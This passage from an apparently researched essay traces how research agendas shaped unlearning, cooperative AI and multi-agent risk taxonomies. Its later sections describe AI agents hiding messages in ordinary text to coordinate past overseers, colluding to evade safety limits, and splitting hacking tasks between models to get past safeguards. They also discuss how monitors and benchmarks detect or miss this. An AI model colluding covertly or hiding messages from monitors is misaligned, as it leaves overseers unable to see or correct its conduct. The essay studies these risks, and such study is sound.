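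At least two workshops in 2025 invited both groups. The organisers of *Machine Unlearning for Generative AI*, a July workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, aimed to bring together experts in AI safety, privacy and policy. They listed copyright, leaks of personal information and harmful knowledge as parts of the same problem. The organisers of *STMUS 2025* (2025), a September workshop in Toulouse, asked for papers on complying with privacy law and on removing undesired knowledge. Critics of the lists would expect the opposite, though the invitations don't show who came or whether the two groups talked to each other.

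Other events had a narrower focus. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Event Report FPF July 2025 Roundtable* (2025) describes a meeting where academic experts discussed unlearning with data protection regulators. Image researchers had their own workshop at a computer vision conference in October, Thakral, Garcia-Olano and colleagues' *2nd Workshop and Challenge on Unlearning and Model Editing* (2025). Several of its organisers also wrote *Genm* (2025), where they said the field had no standard way to test whether an image generator had forgotten a concept while keeping related ones, and introduced a new benchmark. These workshops are therefore most clearly separated into images and text. The list probably didn't cause that separation, since the October workshop was already in its second edition.

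### When a list sends people elsewhere

The usual signs of success may be misleading for a list of limitations. If Barez and colleagues were right, some readers should have stopped trying to control capabilities through unlearning and tried something else. Anyone judging the list by the number of new unlearning papers would count that change as a failure.

The filtering study does what the list's conclusion recommends, though the list may not have inspired it. O'Brien and colleagues published the study at ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. Siddiqui and colleagues also treat unlearning as one defence among several. They want developers to control the training data, the model and the system around it, so that one layer can catch what another misses. It is harder to tell whether companies have changed their practices. EleutherAI points out that developers who mention filtering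 their data don't describe their methods, how much they remove or what effect it has.

Sending too many researchers away from unlearning is risky. Filtering can't help with a model that is already trained, and Siddiqui and colleagues note that it has to catch nearly every relevant document. If a dangerous ability survives, the developer must filter again and pay for another full training run. Unlearning can start from a much smaller set of examples, so a version that lasts would still be valuable. Five months after the list recommended looking for alternatives, Lee and colleagues found their method for slowing relearning.

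## Did the cooperative AI list connect existing fields or create a separate one?

Researchers had studied cooperation for decades in separate fields and under many names, whereas unlearning already had a name when Barez and colleagues wrote about it. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to bring the work on cooperation together as "cooperative AI", and they seem to have partly succeeded. Game theorists, psychologists, lawyers and peace researchers now appear in the same grant lists and lecture programmes. But cooperative AI has also become a group of its own, with a foundation, fellowships and summer schools.

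### A field as a bet

Dafoe and colleagues thought useful conversations about cooperation weren't happening. Researchers had no common goal and no unified theory or vocabulary for carrying ideas between areas. Nobody was deliberately bringing the communities together, particularly those outside AI. Dafoe and colleagues recommended focused discussions that cut across the old areas, because an umbrella term for the existing work would not have solved these problems.

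"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" describes a field as a bet about where productive conversations lie. It points out that calling biology applied chemistry is not very informative, even though living things consist of chemicals. On this view, cooperative AI is worth treating as a field if an economist, a psychologist and a machine learning researcher make more progress by discussing cooperation with each other than by staying in their own departments, even if it is technically a part of multi-agent research. These conversations might not turn out to be productive, and even if they do, people who join them have less time for their old ones.

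Dafoe and colleagues chose the name "cooperative AI" because they wanted a label that conveyed a social purpose, as "safety" and "fairness" do, rather than a subject or a method, as "multi-agent AI" and "game theory" do. But a newcomer who searches for "cooperative AI" will miss most of what researchers wrote about social dilemmas and negotiation before 2020.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" organises the field's problems around four things that cooperation needs: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Preparing for a pandemic takes all four. Governments have to understand one another well enough to agree on who pays, and tell each other the truth about outbreaks. They also have to commit to sharing supplies even though a crisis will tempt them to hoard, and they need institutions to maintain the arrangement.

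A course at the University of Waterloo (2025) still uses all four headings, along with the list's definition of cooperative AI and its example of self-driving cars. Kate Larson, who co-wrote the list, works at Waterloo, so the course isn't evidence of how far the vocabulary has spread.

A unified theory has been slower to develop. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, aims to improve "cooperative intelligence" but says on its website that defining it will take further research. It has funded some of that research, with one grant to Cornell University for a useful definition of intention, including a group's shared intention, and another to the University of Michigan for standard ways to measure how cooperative an AI agent is. The Michigan project began in 2024, so researchers were still working on common measurements four years after the list, even though they had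 common headings.

### One principal or several?

Dafoe and colleagues distinguished cooperative AI from alignment by whose wishes count. In a vertical problem, a machine acts for one person, the principal, whose wishes take priority over the machine's. A horizontal problem involves several principals, and all of their wishes matter.

An email assistant poses a vertical problem if it might send replies that its owner, Ana, wouldn't want. Now suppose that Ana's and Ben's assistants each serve their owner perfectly, and the two assistants have to arrange a meeting. Each can report its owner's free hours honestly or understate them to get a more convenient time. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for Ana, then for Ben.

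| | Ben's assistant is honest | Ben's assistant exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's assistant is honest | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ana's assistant exaggerates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ana's assistant does better for her by exaggerating, whatever Ben's does. She gets 4 instead of 3 if Ben's assistant is honest, and 2 instead of 1 if it isn't. The same is true for Ben. Both assistants therefore exaggerate and each owner gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both assistants had been honest. More obedient assistants wouldn't help, because these two are already doing the best they can for their owners.

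Dafoe and colleagues took the agents' basic preferences as given and left the job of shaping them mostly to alignment researchers. This division helps clarify the problem, since solving alignment would not guarantee that agents cooperate. They also thought alignment researchers gave too little attention to bargaining, trust and commitment.

The boundary between the fields is harder to keep when someone tries to solve the problem. Both assistants could safely be honest if each could verify that the other had committed to honesty. Verifying what a machine is trying to do is a central problem in alignment and interpretability, so Ana and Ben may need the other field's tools.

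Dafoe and colleagues weren't entirely consistent about the boundary between cooperative AI and alignment. They named alignment among the areas that cooperative AI integrates, and one of their diagrams shows a person with an aligned assistant as a kind of cooperation. Someone could cite the paper to justify either reading alignment research or skipping it.

The boundary later became a funding rule. An early call for proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation kept the scope "as wide as possible". The foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) generally excludes work on aligning one AI agent with one person. The foundation is also less likely to give high marks to work on agents that all share the same objective, because it thinks the most important failures occur when objectives differ. This policy is reasonable for a small funder trying not to pay for work that would happen anyway, but it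 also gives applicants a reason to leave alignment out of their proposals.

The foundation has funded several projects close to the boundary with alignment research. Researchers at Harvard are studying how to align an AI system with a group whose members want different things. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk are studying how a model might become spiteful, meaning that it wants to make others worse off. They are testing whether more examples of spiteful behaviour in the training data make a model more likely to acquire that goal during later reinforcement learning. Most alignment researchers would recognise this as a question in their own field.

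Some of the Cooperative AI Foundation's newest doctoral fellows also work on familiar safety problems. According to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), one will do interpretability research, looking inside models for the circuits that let agents coordinate covertly. Another will build tools for overseeing groups of agents, including decoy agents meant to expose collusion.

There are fewer signs of interest from the alignment side, and they mostly involve people with ties to both fields. A 2021 commentary in *Nature* by Dafoe, Larson and four others called for AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians and others, according to a University of Waterloo summary. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest for alignment researchers, highlighted the commentary. But the newsletter's editor, Rohin Shah, worked at DeepMind, and Dafoe and colleagues had thanked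 him for his input on the original list.

*Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment in Humans and Machines*, a 2024 NeurIPS tutorial by Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues, scheduled nearly an hour on institutions, social dilemmas and multi-agent settings. It took cooperative AI to an audience that had come to hear about alignment. Joel Leibo co-wrote the cooperative AI list, and Gillian Hadfield co-wrote the *Nature* commentary and chairs the foundation's board. Because both already link the two fields, the tutorial doesn't show whether alignment researchers without such ties read the cooperative AI literature, though citation counts could.

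### Too much chess

Dafoe and colleagues also complained that machine learning had concentrated on games of pure conflict, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Many of its best-known results came from chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker. Such games are convenient because optimal play is precisely defined and can be computed efficiently from a table of payoffs, but they give machines no practice in cooperating.

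Games of pure conflict are also rare among possible games. If two players have two moves each, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the labels on either player's moves doesn't change the game, so there are 576 ÷ 4 = 144 distinct games, the number Dafoe and colleagues mention. In a game of pure conflict, one player's ranking is the reverse of the other's, so there are 24 ÷ 4 = 6 such games, about 4% of the total. Real situations may not follow the same proportions, but Dafoe and colleagues believed that pure conflict was fairly rare in them too.

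To measure the imbalance, they used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into pure conflict, mixed motives and common interest. They then checked which of these papers other researchers cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

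The difference is large, but most multi-agent citations went elsewhere even in machine learning. Dafoe and colleagues called their keyword sorting a rough proxy, and it measures what people cite more than what they study. Someone writing about robot arms may cite a famous Go program simply to show that reinforcement learning works. Research on conflict can also help with cooperation. For example, counterfactual regret minimisation, a method developed for poker, later improved performance in games with mixed motives.

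Repeating the analysis on papers published since 2020 would be the most direct way to see whether attention has shifted. Less direct evidence suggests that it has, somewhat. Both contests the foundation has helped run at NeurIPS tested cooperation, and its grants have paid for research on negotiation, public goods and shared resources. But Dafoe and colleagues said in 2020 that multi-agent reinforcement learning already seemed to be turning towards games of common interest, such as the card game Hanabi. They also noticed growing interest in mixed motives, including studies of alliances and tax policy. So a continued shift after the list wouldn't show that the list caused it.

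Language models make a repeat of the citation count harder to interpret. Suppose machine learning papers made 1,000 multi-agent citations in 2020, 120 of them to work on games of pure conflict, and 3,000 in 2025, 240 of them to such work. The share would have fallen from 12% to 8% while the number doubled. That could happen because researchers had taken the advice, or because many of the new papers were about language-model agents and games like chess weren't relevant to them. The economics and multi-agent papers could serve as comparison groups, but the list was also meant to influence those researchers.

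### From a workshop to a foundation

Allan Dafoe and colleagues finished a first draft of the list in August 2019 and announced their NeurIPS workshop in September 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation followed in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder. Dafoe and Thore Graepel, who both co-wrote the list, are now trustees of the foundation, and three other co-authors are advisers. The foundation's *Events* page lists two NeurIPS workshops, four summer schools and two contests.

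This makes the list's effect very hard to isolate. Dafoe and colleagues published their paper alongside a workshop and soon had a charity that could pay people to work on the problems, whereas Barez and colleagues published a paper and left readers to act on it. If cooperative AI has grown, the money may have contributed more than the list, although donors might not have given it without a clear account of what it was for.

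In *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, Tilli (2025) gives the foundation's own figures for 2024. CAIF awarded £657,000 in new grants and chose 16 doctoral fellows from 150 applicants. At its second summer school, 74% of attendees said the event had made them keener to pursue a career in cooperative AI. Most participants at a retreat for senior researchers said it had led to new collaborations.

Cecilia Elena Tilli ran the foundation's grants, so this is a self-assessment. She also wrote that it was too early to judge the long-term impact of many of them. The survey results are what one would expect from people who had chosen to attend and had just spent several days with the organisers. As with joint workshops, a fairer test would compare attendees a few years later with applicants who had narrowly missed a place.

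The contests came closer to providing a shared test. In 2023 the foundation funded one based on Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Entrants built agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners whose interests only partly matched their own. The contest drew 672 submissions from 117 teams.

Entrants to the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2024 *Concordia Contest* built agents for Concordia, a framework in which language models create an open-ended world, rather like a tabletop role-playing game. The organisers counted 197 participants and 878 attempted submissions, but only 25 teams entered the final evaluation, and 15 of those beat the best of the organisers' own agents. The winner was a doctoral student at Korea University and the runner-up had no affiliation, so the contest did reach people outside the founding institutions. The organisers' main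 aim was to build a community. The contest's weakness as a scientific test was that the software kept changing while people were submitting agents.

By December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) had listed 12 grants, worth roughly $3 million after converting the pounds and euros. The foundation (2025) added five more the following July. Some of these grants went to work in a range of older fields.

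| Recipient | Amount | Project | Older field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 | A new laboratory on the foundations of cooperation between machines | Game theory and decision theory |
| Stanford University | $500,000 | How people judge whether one agent helped or hindered another | Psychology |
| Harvard University | $233,264 | Combining the wishes of several people into one policy | Social choice, the study of collective decisions |
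| University of Bonn | €172,000 | When large groups of learning agents start to cooperate unprompted | Complex systems |
| Uppsala University | 639,830 kronor | Measuring how well AI systems can coerce others | Peace and conflict research |

Established researchers received much of the early money. Vincent Conitzer, Jakob Foerster and Natasha Jaques, who led three of the first 12 projects, now advise the foundation.

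### A new name for old work?

A sceptic could say that the list mainly renamed work already under way, and its own review of earlier research supports this. People were simulating groups of interacting agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and by the early 2000s they were designing agents for auctions, negotiation and disaster response. In 1997 Kraus argued for interdisciplinary study of mixed motives as well as common interest, which is much of what the list recommended 23 years later. Dafoe and colleagues also wrote that the time had come to "reinvigorate" research on cooperative AI, a word that fits an existing field better than a new one.

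Other people were making similar proposals at the time. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged a white paper that had a similar motivation and was mostly about cooperation between people and machines, and a safety research agenda that dealt partly with cooperation. Without the list, one of those might have become the usual reference.

The early grants fit this objection too. Foerster's laboratory at Oxford used its £166,370 grant to hire its first postdoctoral researcher and grow faster, but it had a broad interest in multi-agent learning. Melting Pot existed before the foundation paid for a contest based on it.

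Supporters can reply that the size of the old field matters less than which problems its researchers chose. In its strategy, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) argued that only a tiny fraction of AI research capacity had gone into understanding and improving how AI systems interact. That could be true despite thousands of papers on multi-agent learning, if most of them dealt with games of conflict or teams of robots that share a goal.

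The Uppsala grant is the best example of a listed problem that became a research project. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues worried that skills useful for cooperation also help with coercion, because an agent that can make believable promises can make believable threats. They asked whether researchers could build tests of how inclined an AI agent is to coerce others. Five years later, the foundation funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher, to find practical ways to measure coercive capabilities. That project would be hard to describe as old multi-agent research under a new name.

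The foundation's priorities have also moved away from the list's. Dafoe and colleagues used self-driving cars as their first example of a cooperation problem, and they recommended studying games of common interest as well as mixed motives. In its 2025 call for proposals, the foundation said it was less excited about narrow applications such as coordination between autonomous vehicles, and it gave lower priority to work on shared objectives. So researchers' choices may have changed more because of what the foundation would fund than because of the list.

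Whether the money changed those choices depends on what the applicants would have done without it. The foundation tries to avoid funding research that would soon happen anyway, but admits that this is often hard to judge. Somebody could check how many of the 134 applicants rejected for the 2024 fellowships did their proposed projects anyway. If most did, the foundation was probably paying for work that would have happened without it.

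### Who meets whom

Work on cooperative AI doesn't seem to be confined to its own venues. The foundation planned workshops at four existing AI conferences and ran both contests at NeurIPS, where it also intended to submit its full report on Concordia. *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, a paper from the Bonn project, went to *PNAS*, which covers all the sciences. Researchers who know nothing about cooperative AI could come across this work in any of these places, which wasn't true of much early work on mechanistic interpretability. But these two publication plans don't show where the other grantees publish or who cites them.

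Attendance at the events has been fairly mixed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) describes a retreat in California that brought together people from technical AI research, AI ethics and AI governance. Later grants went to a Harvard team that will test its methods with people who negotiate in humanitarian crises, and to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which wanted to alert diplomats to the risks of interacting AI agents.

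The foundation has also built links with AI safety organisations. It has supported early-career researchers through MATS, an AI safety training programme. It also worked with AI Safety South Africa on a fellowship in Cape Town, which two funders of AI safety work helped pay for (Cooperative AI Foundation, *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, 2026). Two of the fellows, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, then presented a poster at the 2026 summer school in Toronto.

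The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) describes a broad programme for 45 participants. Nisarg Shah talked about finding proposals that divided groups can all accept, Noam Kolt about designing AI systems to follow the law, and Marc Lanctot about agents that model one another. Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed how agents settle on one of several outcomes. One student team proposed studying how AI systems with secret loyalties might behave among other agents.

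The intended audience for the foundation's summer school has narrowed, however. The foundation advertised an earlier school as an introduction for people in AI, computer science and related subjects such as sociology and economics, but describes the latest as an advanced programme for people already working in or studying cooperative AI. That is a normal step for a growing field, and specialists may learn more from it. But a sociologist who is only curious about AI is less likely to get in, and bringing in such people was one of the list's main aims.

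The field's scope has also shifted, despite the advice to keep it precise. The 2020 definition is about improving joint welfare, but by 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation wanted to "control" cooperation between AI systems, since some of it might be undesirable. In 2025 it published the multi-agent risk report by Hammond and colleagues. In a job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer* (2026), the foundation said that even its basic understanding of cooperative AI might need to evolve, because AI agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected. The job went to Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK government's AI Security Institute (Fernández Ashman, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, 2026).

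## Do the lists on multi-agent risk describe the same problems in different words?

Often they do. Since February 2025, several groups have classified the ways that interacting AI systems can fail. Many of the differences between their categories are useful, because someone defending a network against attackers needs different categories from someone fixing a team of agents that keeps getting its work wrong. Other differences only cause confusion. The same problem is "conflict" in one taxonomy and "miscoordination" in another, and "collusion" can mean keeping prices high, sending hidden messages or jointly evading safety rules.

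### Three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues get their three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) from two questions: whether the agents ought to cooperate, and whether they want the same thing. They use "conflict" more broadly than in everyday speech, to cover any outcome where agents with partly different goals could have made at least one of them better off without making another worse off. Two fishing fleets that exhaust a shared stock are in conflict in this sense, even if the crews are on good terms.

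The report also lists seven risk factors, which can lead to these failures mostly regardless of the agents' goals. It suggests research on each.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | One suggested line of research |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may gain by keeping them private | AI systems that tell the truth |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or their connections changes the whole group | Monitoring networks of agents |
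| Selection pressures | Training or competition rewards bad behaviour | Testing agents with varied partners |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and create feedback loops | Ways to steady such systems |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss joint gains | Letting agents inspect one another |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems together acquire a goal or ability that none has alone | Monitoring a group as if it were one agent |
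| Multi-agent security | Attackers find openings that a single system wouldn't have | Attacking groups of agents as a test |

Several factors can contribute to one failure. Two agents might come into conflict because each has private information, escalate because each reacts to the other, and then fail to make peace because neither can make a credible promise.

The risk factors cover more than the failure modes. Of the 13 case studies Hammond and colleagues matched to their categories, five fit at least one risk factor but no failure mode. One is the flash crash of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. The paper classifies it under network effects and destabilising dynamics, and knowing whether the traders shared a goal wouldn't explain much about it.

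Safety, governance and ethics researchers may care about the same failure for different reasons. Suppose a company uses one AI system to check another's code, and the two collude to let a flaw through. Safety researchers want to know whether such checks still work when the systems can collude. Governance researchers have to decide who is liable for harm that no single system caused, and ethicists ask who is responsible when many people and machines contributed. The report's chapter on these concerns is about five pages long, compared with 33 pages on failure modes and risk factors, and Hammond and colleagues say they wrote mainly from a technical perspective. Governance and ethics readers therefore get much less from the report than technical readers do.

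### Other ways to sort the same failures

In March 2025, a month after the risk report, Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a taxonomy based on records of agents at work. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 records from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes. These fall into three groups: poor system design, "inter-agent misalignment" and inadequate checking of the result. "Misalignment" here covers failures such as ignoring another agent's message or not asking for clarification, which is not what alignment researchers mean by the word.

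MAST is mostly a tool for finding out why a team of agents didn't finish its job. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied it to agents that investigate problems by following a graph. The rate was 15.7% for needlessly repeating a step, 11.8% for disobeying the task instructions, and only 0.8% for withholding information from another agent. A single agent can repeat itself or ignore instructions, so Hammond and colleagues would leave both failures out of their report, though an engineer would want them included.

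*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) starts from the attacker's point of view. Its central claim is that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. It lists ten kinds of threat, from swarms of agents that overwhelm a target to a compromised robot that feeds false readings to the rest of its fleet. Defenders usually assume the worst case, in which all the agents that attackers control work together as one powerful opponent. That assumption makes sense in security, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often ordinary agents cooperate.

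*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks by scale. Micro risks arise among two to five agents, meso risks in groups of dozens or hundreds, and macro risks across a whole system. The taxonomy could help an engineer decide where to put monitoring, though Bisconti and colleagues call it preliminary and had not yet tested it.

The same event can end up under quite different headings:

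| What happens | Hammond and colleagues | Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Bisconti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents pursue their own goals and the group loses | Conflict | Conflict and social dilemmas | Miscoordination |
| Agents with a shared task misunderstand one another | Miscoordination | No separate heading | Coordination failure |
| An error or attack spreads from agent to agent | Network effects | Cascade attacks | Cascading reliability loss |
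| Agents hide messages in ordinary text | Collusion | Collusion and exfiltration | Covert channel formation |

The disagreement over "miscoordination" is the most serious. Suppose one company owns two fishing boats, and both sail to the same spot by mistake. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of problem miscoordination, and a radio would solve it. Now suppose rival companies own the boats and each catches as much as it can. The crews could still overfish even if they talked, so they need a quota that somebody enforces. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of problem conflict, but Bisconti and colleagues call it miscoordination and compare it to a tragedy of the commons.

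The distinction affects what researchers should expect from better AI. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to fade as agents get better at communicating, because one agent can announce a plan and others with the same goal can follow it. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable. A reader who understood "miscoordination" as Bisconti and colleagues do would wrongly conclude that overfishing will probably fade. There doesn't seem to be a good reason for the change in meaning, especially since Bisconti and colleagues say they built on the earlier taxonomy.

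Even people who use the same taxonomy can disagree about what its terms mean. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* describes failure mode 2.4 in the MAST taxonomy as withholding information, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as agents falling out of step and interpreting a target differently. The second paper used MAST to explain three failures among agents that estimate probabilities. Two fitted MAST's categories well, but no category cleanly matched the third, in which the agents settled on a midpoint between their estimates.

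Some new categories are necessary because the systems differ. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from agents that shared a workspace and a program directing them. Agents that work for different people have private information and separate memories, so they have no shared conversation history to lose. But they can fail in ways that MAST doesn't cover, for example when one agent has a useful capability that the others never discover. A single taxonomy for both kinds of system would contain many categories that apply to only one of them.

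### Who cites whom

The groups know of each other's work. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call the risk report an early overview of their field, and Bisconti and colleagues cite both the risk report and MAST. The security paper shares four authors with the risk report (Christian Schroeder de Witt, Igor Krawczuk, Sumeet Motwani and Chandler Smith), but the paper by Bisconti and colleagues shares none with either of the taxonomies it builds on. So at least one outside group took up the report within a year.

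Citations in the other direction are harder to find. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues added a section on rival taxonomies to their paper after its first release. It discusses six recent works on interacting agents but mentions neither MAST nor Bisconti and colleagues. Such omissions are easy to make with so many new taxonomies, but critics of lists also predict them.

The security paper also says that research on the subject is "fragmented across disparate fields" and names seven of them. In response, it introduces another field, multi-agent security, with its own abbreviation. Dafoe and colleagues responded to scattered research on cooperation in much the same way.

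Much of the overlap between the risk report and the security paper by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues is deliberate. Both cover swarm attacks, attacks that combine different models, cascading failures and mass social engineering, and the security paper adapts its account of the flash crash from the report. The security paper also describes possible attackers in more detail and adds governance proposals and a directory of open problems. Despite the shared examples, there is little sign that anyone solved the same problem twice.

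The report lists the flash crash as an example of instability, while the security paper lists it under cascade attacks. Both headings are reasonable, because an attacker could exploit a weakness that also causes accidents. But the word "attack" is not evidence of how often such crashes are deliberate.

### Collusion without a conspiracy

Collusion is a clearer example of when separate vocabularies are useful. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues put "Exclusion and Collusion" first among the possible downsides of cooperative AI, because agents that cooperate well can use that skill against outsiders. Hammond and colleagues later said their paper differed from earlier agendas, including Dafoe's, by also discussing unwanted cooperation. This was a change of emphasis more than a discovery, and three people worked on both papers.

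Economists had studied the problem for much longer. They are mainly interested in whether sellers keep prices above the competitive level. According to Hammond and colleagues, experiments have shown that simple pricing programs can learn to do this without being told to. They also describe a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing programs widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% in markets with two stations, and by 9% across markets with any competition.

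Hammond and colleagues think the German results strongly suggest collusion, but high prices can have other explanations. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that some patterns in simulations look like collusion only because the programs didn't explore enough alternatives. For example, a program might keep its price high because it never tried a lower one that would have earned more.

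Hammond and colleagues define collusion as any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They chose a broad definition partly because older ones don't suit machines. It is hard to say whether a simple trading program intends to collude, and existing law may not cover it. Lawyers distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they don't, but that distinction is less clear when machines can communicate in ways that people wouldn't recognise. The definition also includes agents on the same team that cooperate against the people they work for.

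Security researchers concentrate on secrecy. They worry that agents could hide messages in innocent-looking text to coordinate while an overseer is watching. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5, although nobody had trained either model to do it.

| Literature | What collusion means | How to test for it | Possible remedies |
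|---|---|---|---|
| Economics of pricing | Sellers keep prices above the competitive level | Compare prices or margins with a competitive market | Allow only larger price steps; change how pricing programs learn |
| Hammond and colleagues | AI systems cooperate when people don't want them to | Measure links between agents' behaviour; look inside models for their goals | Change what agents can see, do or gain; reword their messages; adapt the law |
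| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Agents coordinate secretly to share or conceal information | See whether an overseer notices, or whether hidden messages affect decisions | Limit the harm that undetected coordination can do |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Agents coordinate for shared advantage or to save effort | Look for outputs that are unusually alike | Build rule-making and peer assessment into the system |

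These definitions pick out different cases, so they need different tests. Two petrol stations can keep prices high just by watching each other's signs, and a search for hidden messages would find nothing. Two assistants could secretly pass on a customer's private data without affecting any price. Looking for similar outputs can also mislead, because honest sellers raise prices together when oil gets more expensive, and two copies of one model may agree just because they are copies.

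The remedies can also interfere with each other. Some governance proposals would give agents cryptographic identities, and Hammond and colleagues include infrastructure for AI agents among their governance topics. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that such an identity system could help colluding agents confirm whom they are secretly talking to. A governance researcher who doesn't read security papers could easily miss this, so keeping the literatures separate could do real damage.

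### A ban and a rulebook

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested one way to stop collusion. They repeated an earlier experiment in which language models ran rival firms. In each round, two firms decided how much of several goods to sell, and each good's price fell as its total supply rose. The firms couldn't message each other, but in the earlier experiment they had learned to divide the market by specialising in different goods.

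An example with invented numbers shows how two firms can earn more by dividing a market than by competing. Suppose there are two goods, each costs 10 a unit to make, and the price of each is 100 minus the quantity of that good on sale. If both firms sell both goods, each firm sells 30 units of each at a price of 40 and earns 1,800 in total. If each firm takes one good for itself, it sells 45 units and earns 2,025, but buyers pay 55 a unit instead of 40.

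The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, nothing discouraged collusion. In the second, the models' instructions banned it. In the third, a public rulebook set out penalties for collusion and ways to return to good standing. One program checked the market results for signs of coordination, and another applied the rulebook's penalties and kept a permanent log. Neither changed the firms' decisions directly. The researchers used six pairings of models, three with two copies of the same model and three with different models.

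The researchers graded collusion in tiers, with higher tiers being worse. The average tier fell from 3.1 with no safeguards to 1.8 with the enforced rulebook, and severe collusion fell from 45 runs (50%) to five (5.6%). The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion.

The difference is large, but the researchers were testing their own system in a market with only two sellers. The rulebook also combined monitoring, penalties and a public record, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. If the program that looked for coordination relied on the same signs as the grading, firms may have learned to avoid those signs while colluding in another way. An independent team could check for this by measuring what buyers paid.

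All five people who proposed the micro, meso and macro taxonomy worked on this study. It shows a problem with their scale, which treats collusion as a macro risk even though two firms are enough for it. If collusion counts as macro here because the two firms are the whole market, then the number of agents doesn't separate the levels.

The study is also a good example of a bridge paper, since it discusses the risk report, MAST, the micro, meso and macro taxonomy and work on multi-agent security, along with decades of economics. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write that the report's risk factors suggest targets for governance. For example, public logs could reduce information asymmetries, and a fixed ladder of penalties could help with commitment. The report may have helped them explain their design, but they could probably have run much the same study without it, since the market came from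 the earlier experiment and the idea of enforceable rules for agents goes back to the 1990s.

### Nine benchmarks for multi-agent risk

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks and sorts them into ten kinds of risk. One is multi-agent risk, for which it cites the seven risk factors in Hammond and colleagues' report. None of the five reviewers worked on that report, so their citation is better evidence of adoption than a citation from one of its authors would be.

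Nine of the 40 benchmarks dealt mainly with multi-agent risk, more than in any other category. Eight of the nine date from 2025 or 2026, so the report may have encouraged them, but many would probably have appeared anyway, because the number of safety benchmarks for agents of every kind grew fastest in 2025.

The review uses "collusion" in yet another sense, to mean agents coordinating to get around safety limits that apply to each of them individually. The benchmarks it covers differ even more. *ColludeBench* tests for hidden coordination in markets, auctions and similar settings. *Colosseum* tests whether some agents form a secret coalition when they are all supposed to work as one team, for instance to allocate hospital resources. *MultiAgentFraudBench* simulates groups of agents that defraud people on social platforms, and in its simulations collusion roughly doubled their success. A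 model could do well on one benchmark and badly on another, and a table might list both results under "collusion".

The results can also be compatible even when they seem to contradict each other. In 600 runs, the *ColludeBench* auditors caught every case of collusion with no false alarms, whereas Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents could hide messages too well for ordinary monitoring to find. A benchmark can include only the hiding methods its designers thought of, so a perfect score doesn't refute the warning. In *Colosseum*, asking a language model to judge whether agents were colluding wasn't enough for reliable detection, which required measuring how far the agents' choices fell short of the best available outcome for the team.

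Some cases are hard to classify even with a clear definition. In one experiment, researchers divided hacking tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. The pair produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with under 3% for either model alone. Hammond and colleagues list this under both emergent agency and multi-agent security, while Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call it a heterogeneous attack. It would count as collusion under the benchmark review's definition if the models had arranged it themselves, but a person did. Preventing collusion would mean keeping the models from cooperating, whereas here someone has to catch the attacker.

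All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in closed test environments and give agents only a limited set of tools. Six measure safety without checking whether the agents can still do useful work, so a system that refused every request could score well. The reviewers also found that no benchmark tested for failures that spread between agents in real deployments, although all three taxonomies compared above have a heading for failures that spread.

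Researchers could test how much the choice of taxonomy matters with fairly little work. Two teams could label the same few hundred records of agents at work, first with the risk report's categories and then with each of the other taxonomies. If the teams' labels matched much more often under one taxonomy, that would be a reason to prefer it for sorting records. If two taxonomies nearly always grouped the same records together, one of them would probably be unnecessary.

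## Who benefits from each kind of list?

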